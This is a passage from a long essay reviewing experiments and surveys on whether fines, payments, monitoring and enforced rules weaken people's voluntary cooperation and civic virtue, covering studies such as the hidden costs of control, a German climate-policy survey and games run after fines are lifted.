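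If pay spoils people's interest in a task, it should help least with tasks they enjoy. In the raw averages, it helps more with appealing tasks (0.069) than with unappealing ones (0.025), although Cala and colleagues caution that people disagree about which tasks are interesting. More than a quarter of the estimates concern charitable and other prosocial behaviour, the acts closest to civic virtue. The raw average for these estimates is 0.035, so payment still seems to help on average, though slightly less than it does overall.

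Other reviews are more favorable to pay. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, found that individual incentives raised performance by about a third of a standard deviation across 116 studies, with slightly larger effects in the field than in the laboratory. According to Cala and colleagues, however, none of the earlier psychological reviews corrected for publication bias. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (2023), a meta-analysis of research in public administration, reports a small positive effect that varies with the outcome and the level of government. The public administration studies are more relevant to officials than most, but they too measure job performance, and a civil servant can meet every target even if she has come to care less about the public.

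Many of the original experiments were also small. Cala and colleagues cite Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce's review of 82 papers, in which the median experiment had only 15 people per condition. With groups of that size, chance can easily produce a large effect in either direction. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also found that researchers measured performance in different and sometimes inconsistent ways, which makes it easier to find a result by trying several measures.

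### Giving more than the incentive pays for

Researchers can get around the problem of the selfish benchmark by paying people for only the first part of what they give and measuring how much more they give. Suppose a blood bank pays for one donation a year. Someone who normally gives three times has no financial reason to stop at two. If she does, the payment has probably changed how she feels about giving.

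Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, ran an experiment with 2,058 people in villages in northern Senegal. In one game, each person had 1,200 CFA francs, worth about $2, to divide between themselves and a local mosque, school or health facility. In the second, they had 1,000 francs and received another 200 if they gave at least 200. Anyone who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the first game could give the same amount in the second and end up with the same amount of money. If the payment did not affect their other motives for giving, they would have no reason to change their donation. The 1,792 people in this group gave an average of 441 francs without the incentive and 386 with it, about 13 percent less.

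The true effect is probably smaller. People tended to give less in whichever game came second, and 69 percent of them played the incentivized game second, apparently because some interviewers skipped the coin toss that should have decided the order. When Lancker and colleagues allow for this, the estimated fall in giving shrinks from 56 francs to 36 francs (about 8 percent).

Part of what remains may have nothing to do with motives. Participants started the incentivized game with 1,000 francs instead of 1,200, so someone who always gives the same share of their money would give a sixth less. Lancker and colleagues reject this explanation because people who played the incentivized game first did not give less in it. But those people played the plain game second, when people tend to give less anyway, and that could have hidden the difference. The most generous people also cut their giving the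 most, as the theory of crowding out predicts, but people who give an unusually large amount on one occasion tend to give less on another whether or not anyone pays them.

Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, varied the private payment and the public benefit separately. They asked 31 people to make 210 choices each about whether to accept an uncomfortable electric shock in return for a charitable donation of up to $20. In one phase they got nothing for themselves, and in the other they were offered between $0 and $10. Payment made participants more willing to accept the shock overall, but the more they stood to earn, the less they cared about the size of the donation.

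That pattern could arise without any loss of good will. Once most people accept because of the money, a larger donation can sway only the few who still refuse, and they may be the ones who most dislike shocks. The results for the smallest payments are harder to explain without a loss of good will. People were generally less willing to accept a shock for little or no money in the paid phase than for no money in the unpaid phase, although an offer of $0 was the same in both. This looks like categorical crowding out. But $0 may seem mean when other offers are worth $10, and 31 people are too few to conclude much from.

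Most of these experiments concern acts that mainly benefit others, whereas many civic acts also benefit the person who does them. Someone who gets vaccinated protects herself as well as her neighbours, so she needs less public spirit to do it, and a payment has less of it to damage. *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* (2026) argues that incentives do not harm prosocial motivation when people act from mixed motives. Researchers disagree about the effects of paying people to get vaccinated. Florian Schneider and colleagues reported in 2023 that financial incentives had no negative unintended consequences, while Johnny Huynh and colleagues reported in 2026 that they harmed intrinsic motivation.

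### How large the loss is, and what would settle the rest

In studies that can estimate how much good will an incentive drives out, the loss is usually partial. In Senegal it was at most 8 to 13 percent of what people gave. Among Irlenbusch and Ruchala's students, the mere presence of a bonus reduced contributions beyond self-interest by about a fifth. The larger effects come from a survey about a hypothetical payment, one group of Swedish women, and Haifa, where selfish parents might have behaved the same way. The attendance bonus that increased absence among retail apprentices is better-controlled evidence of an incentive doing harm, but turning up for a paid job is only partly a civic matter.

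Fines and payments seem most likely to reduce willing cooperation when they are small, unexplained, and applied to people who were already cooperating. Penalties seem least likely to do so when the whole group knows about them and understands their purpose. We don't know how often real fines and payments fit either description, because the experimenters chose their settings and nobody has sampled the rules people live under.

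The Swedish payment deterred about two in five of the women who would otherwise have come forward, one of the largest losses in this literature. If decent officials reacted as badly as that to the cap in the earlier example, the cap would still be worth having, because its break-even point was about 62 percent. It would not be worth having if harm were only proportional to what officials take, because the break-even point would then be 22 percent. The comparison is rough, because declining a blood test is very different from abusing an office.

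A better experiment could resolve the dispute about Haifa. Researchers could have many day care centres tell parents at the start of the year that no child will ever lose a place because of lateness, and then introduce a fine at half of them. If parents had been punctual only because they feared something worse than a fine, lateness should rise everywhere after the announcement, and the fine should then reduce it. If the fine itself weakens their sense of obligation, lateness should rise further at the centres that introduce it. Setting the fine at 10 shekels in some centres and 100 in others would show whether a heavier penalty makes up for the weaker sense of obligation. Asking parents beforehand how they feel about keeping a teacher waiting would show whether it is the conscientious parents who change.

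## Does distrust make people less trustworthy?

Under the fine in Haifa, parents could still come late if they paid. Many rules written for knaves take the choice away instead, for example by setting a minimum that everyone has to meet. Researchers can use a minimum to test for crowding out in much the same way as the payment in Senegal, because someone who already does more than the minimum has no material reason to change.

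### The hidden costs of control

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, built such a test around a two-player game. An agent, who plays an employee, holds 120 units. A principal, who plays the employer, has nothing. The agent decides how many units to give her, and the experimenters double whatever he gives, so if he gives 20 he keeps 100 and she gets 40. Before he decides, she can leave the choice to him or require him to give at least 10. A selfish agent gives nothing if she leaves him free and 10 if she doesn't, so a principal who expects a knave should impose the minimum.

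In the experiment, agents gave about 23 units on average when the principal left them free and about 17.5 when she imposed the minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. These complaints match two of the mechanisms that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose, bad news and loss of autonomy. Falk and Kosfeld also varied the minimum, and suggest that control may benefit the principal only when she can enforce a high one, much as a large fine can work where a small one backfires.

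Later experiments have mostly confirmed that control drives out some generosity, but not that it leaves the principal worse off. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10. The loss of generosity did not outweigh the gain from the minimum, and most principals chose to control, unlike those in the original study. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions with 476 participants and also found that control had hidden costs, but that these were usually too small to make it a bad idea.

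Control forces the least generous agents to give more, but it can also lead others to give less. Suppose one agent would freely give a principal nothing and another would give her 30 units. Requiring at least 10 gains her 10 units from the first. If the second resents the requirement and cuts his gift to 15, she loses 15 units, which is the hidden cost of control. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, measured both effects when they repeated the game. Control gained the principal 8.31 points on average and lost her 6.88. The difference of 1.43 was too small to distinguish from zero, but more of her income came from people who gave because they had to.

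Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants the original study's questionnaire about how motivated they would feel at work in imaginary situations. The answers resembled the original ones, even though behaviour in the game did not. People seemed to object to control more strongly on paper than when they were playing for money. The researchers then had another 228 people play the game for a flat fee, so that nobody's earnings depended on what they did. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. One possible reason is that agents gave up no real money by being generous, so they promised more when trusted and could withdraw more when controlled.

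### When people accept control

An employee who would be furious to find her manager reading her email may accept a company policy that allows it. Schnedler and Vadovic cite the American telephone company Verizon, which told its staff that it might monitor their communications to protect "employees, company assets and other legitimate business reasons". The policy singled nobody out and protected something the company already owned, and they expected either feature to make control more acceptable.

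Their explanation relies on guilt. Suppose an agent feels guilty when he gives less than he thinks the principal expects. If he gives *x* and thinks she expects *μ*, then for any *x* up to *μ* his utility is

120 − *x* − *θ* × 2(*μ* − *x*)

where *θ* measures how much guilt bothers him. Giving one more unit costs him 1 and relieves guilt worth 2*θ*, so if *θ* is above one half he gives exactly what he thinks she expects. Control affects him only by changing *μ*. If he thought she expected 30 and takes the minimum as a sign that she expects only 12, he will give 12. If the minimum tells him nothing about her expectations, he will still give 30.

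Schnedler and Vadovic tested this with two new versions of the game. In one, the agent had an even chance of being replaced by a computer program that gave as little as the rules allowed. The principal had to decide whether to impose the minimum without knowing which she faced. In the other, the principal started with some money, the agent could take some of it, and control only stopped him from taking. The possible payoffs were the same as in the original game.

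| Version of the game | Agents who gave less when controlled | Average hidden cost | Principals who controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control applies to one agent | 37% | 6.88 points | 23 of 33 |
| Control also applies to a selfish program | 9% | 2.06 points | 32 of 33 |
| Control protects the principal's money | 11% | none | 32 of 36 |

The result in the bottom row is partly due to luck. One agent gave everything he had when controlled and nothing when free. Without him, there would have been a hidden cost, though still a significantly smaller one than in the original game.

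The computer program is designed to act as a knave, which brings the second version close to Hume's maxim. The agent knows that the principal can't tell whether she is facing him or the program, so he has little reason to take the minimum personally. All 33 agents in this version expected the principal to impose it, so they learned little from it about her opinion of them, just as Brennan and Buchanan's builder learns little from his contract.

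This is good evidence for defenders of the knave principle, although the groups were small and the agent's choice counted only half the time in the version with the program. The result suggests that a general rule with an obvious purpose does much less damage than a rule aimed at someone under suspicion.

### What Germans say about enforced rules

People can dislike even a rule that applies to everyone. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports an April 2022 survey that asked 3,306 Germans about five climate policies, such as keeping cars out of city centres, and 1,976 of them about five Covid policies as well. Respondents rated how far they agreed with following each policy, on a scale from 0 to 4, once assuming that the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and once assuming that the government enforced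 it. Someone who agrees less under enforcement shows control aversion, meaning that she is less willing to do something when it is compulsory.

Sixty-three percent of respondents agreed to keep their living rooms no warmer than 21°C if the policy was voluntary. If the government enforced it, 25 percent agreed, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 11 to 43 percent. Across the ten policies, opposition under enforcement ranged from about a fifth of respondents for wearing masks to about three-fifths for eating less meat. The average drop in agreement was 52 percent larger for climate policies than for Covid policies.

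Nobody could have felt singled out by these rules. For the climate policies, the best predictor of control aversion was the feeling that an enforced policy "restricts my freedom". Falk and Kosfeld's agents complained about both distrust and lost freedom, and applying a rule to everyone addresses only the distrust. People who rated themselves as more altruistic agreed more with the voluntary policies but were also more averse to control, as the theory of crowding out predicts.

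Making masks and travel limits compulsory raised average agreement with them among respondents who were convinced that these measures worked, and among those who felt that the measures didn't restrict their freedom at all. Many of these respondents may have been conditional cooperators, who will put up with a mask if everyone else has to wear one.

Schmelz and Bowles had expected this reaction to be more common. They presented the climate policies to some respondents as protection against free riders and to others as a shared moral duty. Neither presentation made much difference. This is some evidence against Brennan and Buchanan's argument that restraining knaves reassures everyone else, and against Bentham's idea that penalties teach a moral lesson. But reading a few words in a survey is a weak substitute for seeing one's neighbours obey a law.

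Belief in a climate policy's effectiveness was linked to less control aversion for some policies, but not for the two most intrusive, on meat and room temperature. Even where there was a link, control aversion could be the cause of people's doubts about a policy. Schmelz and Bowles give the example of a keen driver who worries about the climate and finds it more comfortable to believe that car bans don't work.

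The larger problem is that it is unclear what people meant by their answers. Schmelz and Bowles wanted to know whether people were comfortable doing what the policy asked, not whether they would obey the law or vote for it. They avoided asking about obedience because most Germans would presumably say they would comply. But someone who gladly leaves her car at home and objects to car bans on principle might give the enforced version a low score to express that objection. She would count as control-averse even if she were as willing as ever to take the bus.

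In earlier rounds of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures accurately predicted how many people later got vaccinated or used tracing apps. This supports the answers about voluntary policies but doesn't test the answers about enforced ones, and control aversion is the difference between the two sets of answers. In the experiments that Schmelz ran with Ziegelmeyer and Ploner, people reacted to control more strongly in questionnaires than in a game for money, which is another reason for caution. The survey is good evidence that many Germans resent enforcement, but weaker evidence that they would do less for the climate because of it.

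Schmelz and Bowles don't conclude that governments should give up mandates. They describe how a ban on petrol cars in city centres could succeed even if it made people care less about driving an electric car for the climate's sake. If the ban put enough electric cars on the road, charging stations would become common and the cars would cost less to make, and people would keep buying them for those reasons.

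### Why distrust is hard to unlearn

A principal who controls everyone also loses a chance to learn which agents are trustworthy. Suppose every agent gives exactly 10 under control. Without control, knaves give nothing, while reciprocators, who repay trust with generosity, give 40. If a share *p* of agents are reciprocators, the principal receives an average of 40*p* per agent by trusting them, which is more than she receives under control whenever *p* is above 25 percent.

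Suppose the principal believes that only 20 percent of agents are reciprocators. She expects 8 from trust, so she controls them, and every agent gives her 10, just as she predicted. In fact 60 percent are reciprocators and trust would bring her 24, but she could control agents for years without seeing any sign of this.

The opposite mistake, too much trust, tends to correct itself. A principal who believes that 60 percent of agents are reciprocators when only 20 percent are will trust them and expect 24. She gets 8, sees that four agents in five give her nothing, and starts to control them. But too much distrust may last indefinitely if principals learn only from their own experience. A manager who has closely supervised staff for thirty years may know very little about how they would behave without supervision.

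The distrustful principal could test her belief by trusting ten agents. She would expect to lose 2 units per agent, or 20 in all. If 60 percent of agents are reciprocators, the chance that two or fewer of the ten reciprocate is only about 1 percent, so she would almost certainly discover her mistake.

With higher stakes, the experiment looks less attractive. If a trusted knave took 100 units from her instead of giving nothing, trust would bring in

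0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100 = −16

and she would be right to control people even though most of them are reciprocators. Brennan and Buchanan's point about the worst officials applies here too. A fire department can safely stop asking for doctors' notes for a month to see what happens, but a treasury that stops auditing its ministers might find the lesson very expensive.

Real agents also reveal more about their motives than the ones in this example. Under a minimum of 10, Falk and Kosfeld's agents still gave about 17.5 on average, so an attentive principal could have noticed that some were generous. The example fits best where a rule leaves no room to do more than it requires. When employers withhold income tax from everyone's pay, for instance, the tax office can't tell who would have paid willingly.

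### Distrust and regulation across countries

In the example, control hides people's trustworthiness without changing it. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) describes how a whole society's distrust could be self-fulfilling. In its model, people grow up either civic or uncivic, and each can then start a business. A civic owner harms nobody, while an uncivic owner earns between 0 and 1 but does harm *e*, which exceeds 1, for example by polluting a river. Citizens vote on whether new businesses should need a permit. The officials who issue permits come from the same population. Civic officials refuse everyone, and uncivic ones sell permits for a bribe of ½, which only uncivic owners are willing to pay.

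Let *α* be the share of civic people. Leaving out one very small term, average welfare without regulation is

½ − (1 − *α*)*e*

and with regulation it is

½(1 − *α*)² × (¾ − *e*)

The square appears because, under regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official. Even then, only the half of uncivic owners who expect to earn more than the bribe will pay it. If *e* is 1.5, voters do better with regulation whenever fewer than about 63 percent of people are civic. Voters may know that officials are corrupt, but even a corrupt official keeps out some polluters. Aghion and colleagues use this to explain why people with bad governments often want more government.

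Regulation also changes whether civic or uncivic people do better. Under regulation, an uncivic person comes out ahead by ⅜(1 − *α*), a third of it from business profits and two-thirds from bribes. People who expect regulation therefore have reason to become uncivic, and the more of them do, the more regulation everyone wants. If people expect little regulation, civic people do slightly better, so people have reason to become civic and demand for regulation falls. Two countries could start out much alike and end up at opposite extremes because their citizens expected different things of one another.

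In the model, regulation does harm by giving dishonest officials something to sell. This differs from Frey's argument, because nobody in the model resents being distrusted. The good outcome without regulation also depends on the convenient assumption that civic owners are slightly more productive than uncivic ones. If dumping waste in the river saved money, as it often does, an unregulated society would reward knaves too.

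The data fit the first half of the model well. Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries, measuring distrust by the share of people who said one can't be too careful in dealing with others. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation across countries in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. The link remains after controlling for income, education and population, but it does not hold among poor countries alone. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to the former communist countries, which had recently deregulated while their citizens were still distrustful.

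Surveys of individuals also suggest that distrust makes people want control. In the former communist countries, people who distrusted others were four percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, twice the effect of being unemployed. But some of these people may have distrusted others because others really were untrustworthy, in which case wanting more control was reasonable.

The evidence that regulation in turn causes distrust is much weaker. Aghion and colleagues look for this effect after the fall of communism by comparing how survey answers changed between about 1990 and 2000 in former communist countries and in richer market economies. The share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in the former communist countries, and distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 points more. Distrust of other people in general rose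 by only 2.5 points more, which is not statistically significant, though the rise was clearer among the young.

These countries were loosening state control. This is consistent with the model, in which communism is a complete ban on private business, leaving no permits to sell, and the years after it are a period of corrupt regulation. But a defender of the knave principle would also expect bribery to spread when a state loosens control over people who don't trust each other. Output was also collapsing, which could have turned people against their governments whatever the rules were.

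### Does teaching self-interest spread it?

If expectations can shape character, then even without a rule, people might become more selfish from hearing that everyone else is. The economist Robert Frank wrote that the theory of self-interest encourages us to expect the worst of other people and so "brings out the worst in us", because we are afraid of being the only one who behaves well. Economics students hear more about self-interest than almost anyone, so researchers have often studied them.

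In *How Learning Economics Makes You Antisocial*, Etzioni (2016) describes one of the first experiments, by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames. Participants divided tokens between a private account and a public fund. Everyone gained if they all put all their tokens in the fund, but a player could gain more by keeping hers while the others contributed. Economics students contributed less than other people.

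A comparison like this can't show that economics courses made the students selfish. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out that selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. When researchers ask students about their motives instead of watching what they do, a course might also make students more willing to admit selfishness without making them more selfish.

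Frank and his colleagues tried to avoid the first problem by questioning students at the start and end of a semester. They asked how likely the students and other people were to return a lost envelope of money, or to report a billing error in their own favour. According to the psychologist Adam Grant, three classes gave similar answers in September. By December, students who had taken a course in game theory expected more selfishness from others and were less willing to return the envelope or report the error themselves. This comes closer to testing the effect of teaching, but the students only said what they would do, so the second problem remains.

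Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, addressed both problems. They measured selfishness by experiment and compared changes over time between groups to separate the effect of teaching from students' choice of subject. They studied four intermediate microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on students' self-interest, or on how selfish they thought other people were, whatever the course taught. In an earlier presentation, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (2019), they had suggested several ways a course might change people, such as giving them an excuse for selfish behaviour or leading them to adjust their values to fit what they were learning. Bowles, one of the researchers, has long warned that assuming selfishness can make people more selfish, so he is unlikely to have designed the study to exonerate economics.

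Girardi explains in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that the students all attended one university, the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Most students on an intermediate course have already taken an introductory one, so the study could have missed an earlier effect. The result still makes it less likely that describing people as selfish is enough to make them so. It has less bearing on rules that treat people as selfish, because a student can assume that a lecture on self-interest is about somebody else, while an agent whose principal has just decided to control him will find it harder to assume that the rule is meant for others.

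## Does the effect last, or do firm rules build good habits?

Civic virtue is a disposition, so whether a rule has damaged it depends on how people behave after the rule is gone, or in situations it never covered. An agent who gives less because a principal controls him may be as generous as before once she stops. Critics of the knave principle expect people to behave worse in these cases than if they had never lived under the rule, and some experiments have found this. Kogelmann thinks people who have to act well get used to it, so he expects them to behave better, as other experiments have found.

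### After the fines and bonuses end

In *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025) had 500 students at the University of St. Gallen play employers and workers. An employer offered a wage and named the effort she wanted, from 1 to 20. A worker who accepted could then choose any effort. Each unit was worth 35 to her, and each unit above the first cost him 7, so a selfish worker would take the wage and give 1. In some rounds the employer could add a fine for missing her target or a bonus for meeting it. The fine or bonus could be at most 80, enough to make an effort of 12 profitable for a selfish worker.

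Some students played ten rounds with fines or bonuses and then ten without, usually with a different partner each time. Their effort averaged 6.29 while incentives were available and 1.84 afterwards. A comparison group that never had incentives averaged 4.24 in the same later rounds. Ten rounds of trading good wages for good work might have made that group unusually cooperative, but it had also averaged 4.51 in its first ten rounds, well above the 1.84 of the workers who had come from incentives.

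Gächter and colleagues conclude that effort fell mainly because employers offered lower wages. Among workers who gave more than the minimum, a higher wage still brought more effort. But employers had some reason to be wary of offering more. When an incentive was strong enough to make meeting the target worthwhile, about three quarters of workers gave exactly the target, most of the rest gave the minimum, and hardly anyone gave more. After ten rounds of this, an employer had seen little sign that workers respond to generosity with extra effort, much like the principal who controls everyone and never finds out whom she could have trusted.

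It matters whether the workers or the employers changed. If incentives had made workers less inclined to return a favour, better wages would not restore their effort, and they would take the new attitude to their next job. If employers have only lost confidence in the workers, an employer who risks paying a good wage can recover much of the effort. A researcher who measured only effort would see the same fall in both cases and might attribute it to a change in the workers' character.

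The workers did change somewhat, though. Gächter and colleagues estimate that even at the same wage of 200, 64 percent of workers who had previously had incentives would give the minimum effort, against 47 percent of those who had not. Average effort would be 3.49 in the first group and 4.63 in the second. Effort also rose less steeply with wages in the first group. The lower-wage explanation fits best in a version of the experiment that kept the same two people paired throughout. There the fall in wages was the only statistically clear change, and effort after incentives averaged 12.55, compared with 16.91 in pairs that never had them.

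Workers' experience before the incentives also mattered. Those who had ten rounds of trust before facing fines or bonuses reduced their effort about half as much as those who started with incentives, and the reduction in the trust-first group was not statistically significant.

Critics raise the same worry about conservation schemes in which governments and charities pay farmers and other land users to protect forests or water. They fear that people who come to expect payment will stop conserving when it ends. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 real-life users of natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation on average, and there was no crowding out after they stopped. They worked better where local users benefited from conservation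 than where outsiders did, but who benefited made no systematic difference to what people did after the payments ended.

These participants are closer than Swiss undergraduates to the people critics worry about, and the sample is larger. But losses in some places and gains in others can average out to no loss. The participants were also playing a game, and Vorlaufer and colleagues doubt how far the results apply elsewhere. Someone who keeps sparing imaginary trees for a few rounds after the payments end might still cut down real ones when a five-year contract runs out.

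*Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) found no immediate loss either. Contributions to a common pot stayed above their usual level just after the researchers withdrew rewards and penalties, and the effect of rewards lasted longer than that of penalties.

### Generosity learned under rules

Kogelmann claims that constraints improve people, so evidence that they do no harm is not enough to support him. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested a related idea by assigning each of 96 people to one of two environments. In both, pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Each player earned 4 in a round if both cooperated and 1 if neither did.

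In the first environment, a player who exploited a cooperative partner earned 5, and the pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another round together. Suppose the partner would never cooperate again after being exploited. The cheat gains 1 at once and then loses 3 in every later round, and he can expect seven of those:

gain 1, lose 3 × 7 = 21

In the second environment, cheating a partner paid 6, and the chance of another round was only one in eight. A player who cheated gained 2 and could expect to lose 3 × 1/7, or about 0.4, in later rounds. Most players learned to cooperate in the first environment and to cheat in the second.

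Everyone then divided some money with a passive recipient. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7 percent, and people from the other environment gave 9.5 percent. These recipients had played the earlier games too, so Peysakhovich and Rand ran another version online, in which 237 people gave to recipients who had not. People from the cooperative environment gave 27.4 percent in this version, and the others gave 16.5 percent. In a further experiment, people from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness.

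The effect was much weaker among people who did well on a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. This fits the idea that players had picked up a habit, since people who stop to think are more likely to notice that cooperation no longer benefits them.

The experiment has no neutral group, so it can't show whether the first environment made people generous or the second made them mean. Neither environment had fines or inspectors. Players cooperated because they expected to meet again, so they had little reason to feel distrusted or controlled.

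Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, supplied the inspector. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds online in groups of three, contributing points to a common pot. Some groups had no enforcement. In the others, each player faced a 5 to 20 percent chance of inspection every round, and anyone caught lost 1.5 points for each point they had held back. This would not have troubled a knave. Holding back a point earned him at least 0.5, and even at the highest inspection rate the expected fine was only

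0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3

Players contributed an average of 83 percent of what they could with inspections and 46 percent without. Afterwards, players who had faced inspections gave a stranger 32.4 percent of a new sum, compared with 25.3 percent for the rest. Inspections did not directly make players more inclined to punish selfishness. The groups without inspections weren't quite a neutral comparison, because their members had just spent ten rounds with people who contributed, on average, less than half of what they could.

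The gain in generosity may also have been short-lived. Players who divided the money straight after the group game gave 36.8 percent if they had faced inspections and 25.2 percent if they had not. Among those who played one other short game first, the figures were 28.1 and 25.5 percent. A habit should last through one short game, but the difference between the two orders could be chance.

A defender of the knave principle would choose a stronger penalty than a weak fine, and Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) tested a much harsher one in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*. Groups of four contributed to two identical common pots at the same time, for twenty rounds. In some groups, one pot had a required minimum, and anyone who gave less lost all their income from that pot for the round. The other pot had no rule.

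Contributions to the unregulated pot also rose, by roughly 30 to 40 percent as much as contributions to the regulated one. After the rule ended, people who had been under it still contributed more than those who had not, both with their old partners and with strangers. They expected others to give more and were more willing to match what others gave. So a penalty severe enough to deter a knave appears to have strengthened conditional cooperation even where the penalty didn't apply.

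Tightening the rule slowly apparently mattered more than letting people vote on it, though Frey's theory suggests that a rule people vote for should do better than one imposed on them. In the first comparison, the effect on the unregulated pot grew over time only in groups that voted on their own minimum, but those groups had also raised the minimum gradually. When Engl and colleagues imposed the same gradual increase on other groups, the effect grew there too.

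Part of the explanation may be that people treat others as they have been treated. According to *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018), fines make people more cooperative later mostly because they met more cooperative partners while the fines were in force. They then cooperate more with their next partners, who do the same in turn, so the effect grows.

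Fines also make it harder to tell who is cooperating willingly. In *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2024) found that in the early rounds of an experiment, having previously faced fines made players cooperate less. Compared with meeting a partner who cheated, meeting one who cooperated with no fine in place raised a player's own cooperation by 10 percent. The increase was only 5 percent if the partner had cooperated with a fine in place.

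This may help explain why Gächter's workers became less cooperative while Engl's contributors became more so. The workers mostly gave exactly what the fine or bonus had bought, so employers saw little good will to repay. The contributors saw their whole group giving generously, even to a pot with no rule. The employers also set the fines themselves and profited from them, while the rule on the common pot applied to everyone and enriched nobody. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and neither team tested whether the same penalty has a different effect when the person who sets it profits from it.

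### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

Bruno Frey has also worked on an account of lasting change that needs neither resentment nor habit. In *More order with less law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000) describe a client who decides whether to hire a contractor. If she doesn't hire him, each gets 50 cents. If she does and he performs, each gets 150 cents. If he cheats, a court may enforce the contract, in which case she still gets 150 and he gets 120 after legal costs. If the court doesn't enforce it, she gets 20 and he gets 250.

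Some contractors never cheat because they would feel too bad about it. The others care only about money. The outcome depends on how likely the court is to act.

| Chance of enforcement | Client's average return from hiring a known cheat | Contractor's average return from cheating | Disposition that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 237 | Honesty |
| 50% | 85 | 185 | Dishonesty |
| 90% | 137 | 133 | Neither |

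With weak enforcement, a client is better off hiring no one than hiring a cheat, so she hires only contractors she believes to be honest. Honest contractors earn 150 and cheats earn 50. With medium enforcement, she expects 85 even from a cheat, so she hires anyone and stops caring about character. Cheats now earn 185, while honest contractors still earn 150. With strong enforcement, cheating no longer pays, so everyone performs and both types earn the same. On these payoffs, enforcement is medium when the chance of it is between about 23 and 77 percent.

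Bohnet and colleagues assume that a disposition spreads when the people who have it earn more. In their view, people take on a disposition without deciding to, and are more likely to do so if it is successful and common around them. In their model, honesty therefore grows under weak enforcement, shrinks under medium enforcement, and stays the same under strong enforcement. The result gives Frey some support, but a defender of the knave principle can also use it, since strong enforcement secures good conduct immediately and doesn't reduce honesty in the model.

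Honesty grows under weak enforcement only if clients can recognize it. If they can't tell honest contractors from cheats, the cheats earn more wherever clients hire at all, as in Brennan's game about promises, and weak enforcement makes honesty decline. Grameen Bank and similar lenders, which lend to poor people without collateral, try to recognize honest borrowers by judging their character.

To test the model, Bohnet and colleagues had 154 students play for nine rounds. Enforcement was weak, medium or strong in the first three rounds, with the chances shown in the table, and weak for everyone in the last six. Most students met a new partner each round. Among these students, the share of hired contractors who performed rose from 41 percent in the fourth round to 77 percent in the ninth. Thirty-three of the 69 contractors switched from cheating to performing, and none switched back.

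The last round is especially informative because students had no later rounds to consider. In a separate session where partners stayed together, cooperation fell from 100 percent to zero in that round, which suggests those students had behaved well for the sake of later rounds. The students who kept meeting new partners, however, performed more often at the end than at any earlier point under weak enforcement.

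But the model's process can't explain this. The students were anonymous, so clients couldn't tell which contractors were honest, and the model predicts that honesty will decline under those conditions. The researchers did announce after each round how many contractors had performed, and clients were more trusting after a good round. Contractors may have come to care about the group's record, though a selfish one would still have cheated at the end.

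"More order" also needs qualification. In the last round, 35 of the 69 clients still refused to hire, and only 38 percent of the possible contracts went through.

There is less evidence that medium enforcement damages honesty, since students spent at most three rounds under it. Bohnet and colleagues score each group's history, adding a point for every past round of weak enforcement and subtracting one for every past round of medium enforcement. Groups with higher scores performed more, as predicted. But everyone's score rose by one in each of the later rounds, so the score partly measures how long people had been playing.

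### What an hour can show about character

Stagnaro's participants finished in 10 to 15 minutes, Bohnet's in about 45, and Gächter's in two hours, which is too little time to form a character. If a few minutes of inspections can make people more generous, a few minutes of a different experience can probably reverse the effect. Participants may also have carried over an idea of how people in that particular study were behaving, which would leave what they valued (*v* in the earlier notation) unchanged.

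Short experiments can still show the direction of an effect. Years of the same experience might change people much more, or less than expected if they get used to a rule and stop thinking about it. Even in Haifa, where lateness stayed high after the fine ended, the researchers watched for only four more weeks.

Surveys can reflect a lifetime of experience, but it is hard to tell from them what caused what. Stagnaro and colleagues found that Americans with more confidence in the police and the courts gave slightly more to a stranger, with a correlation of about 0.08 in samples of 707 and 1,705 people. Good institutions may have made these people more generous, or more generous people may think better of the police and the courts.

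A study that could settle the question would have to run for years. Suppose a state randomly assigned two hundred town offices to one of three ways of handling expense claims: strict audits with heavy penalties, occasional audits with light ones, or a request to be honest. After three years, the state would end the audits in half of the audited offices, and researchers would follow the staff for another three. They would check claims against travel records and watch for behavior no audit covers, such as whether clerks tell residents who have overpaid. They would also ask staff, in separate questions, what they thought was right and what they expected their colleagues to do.

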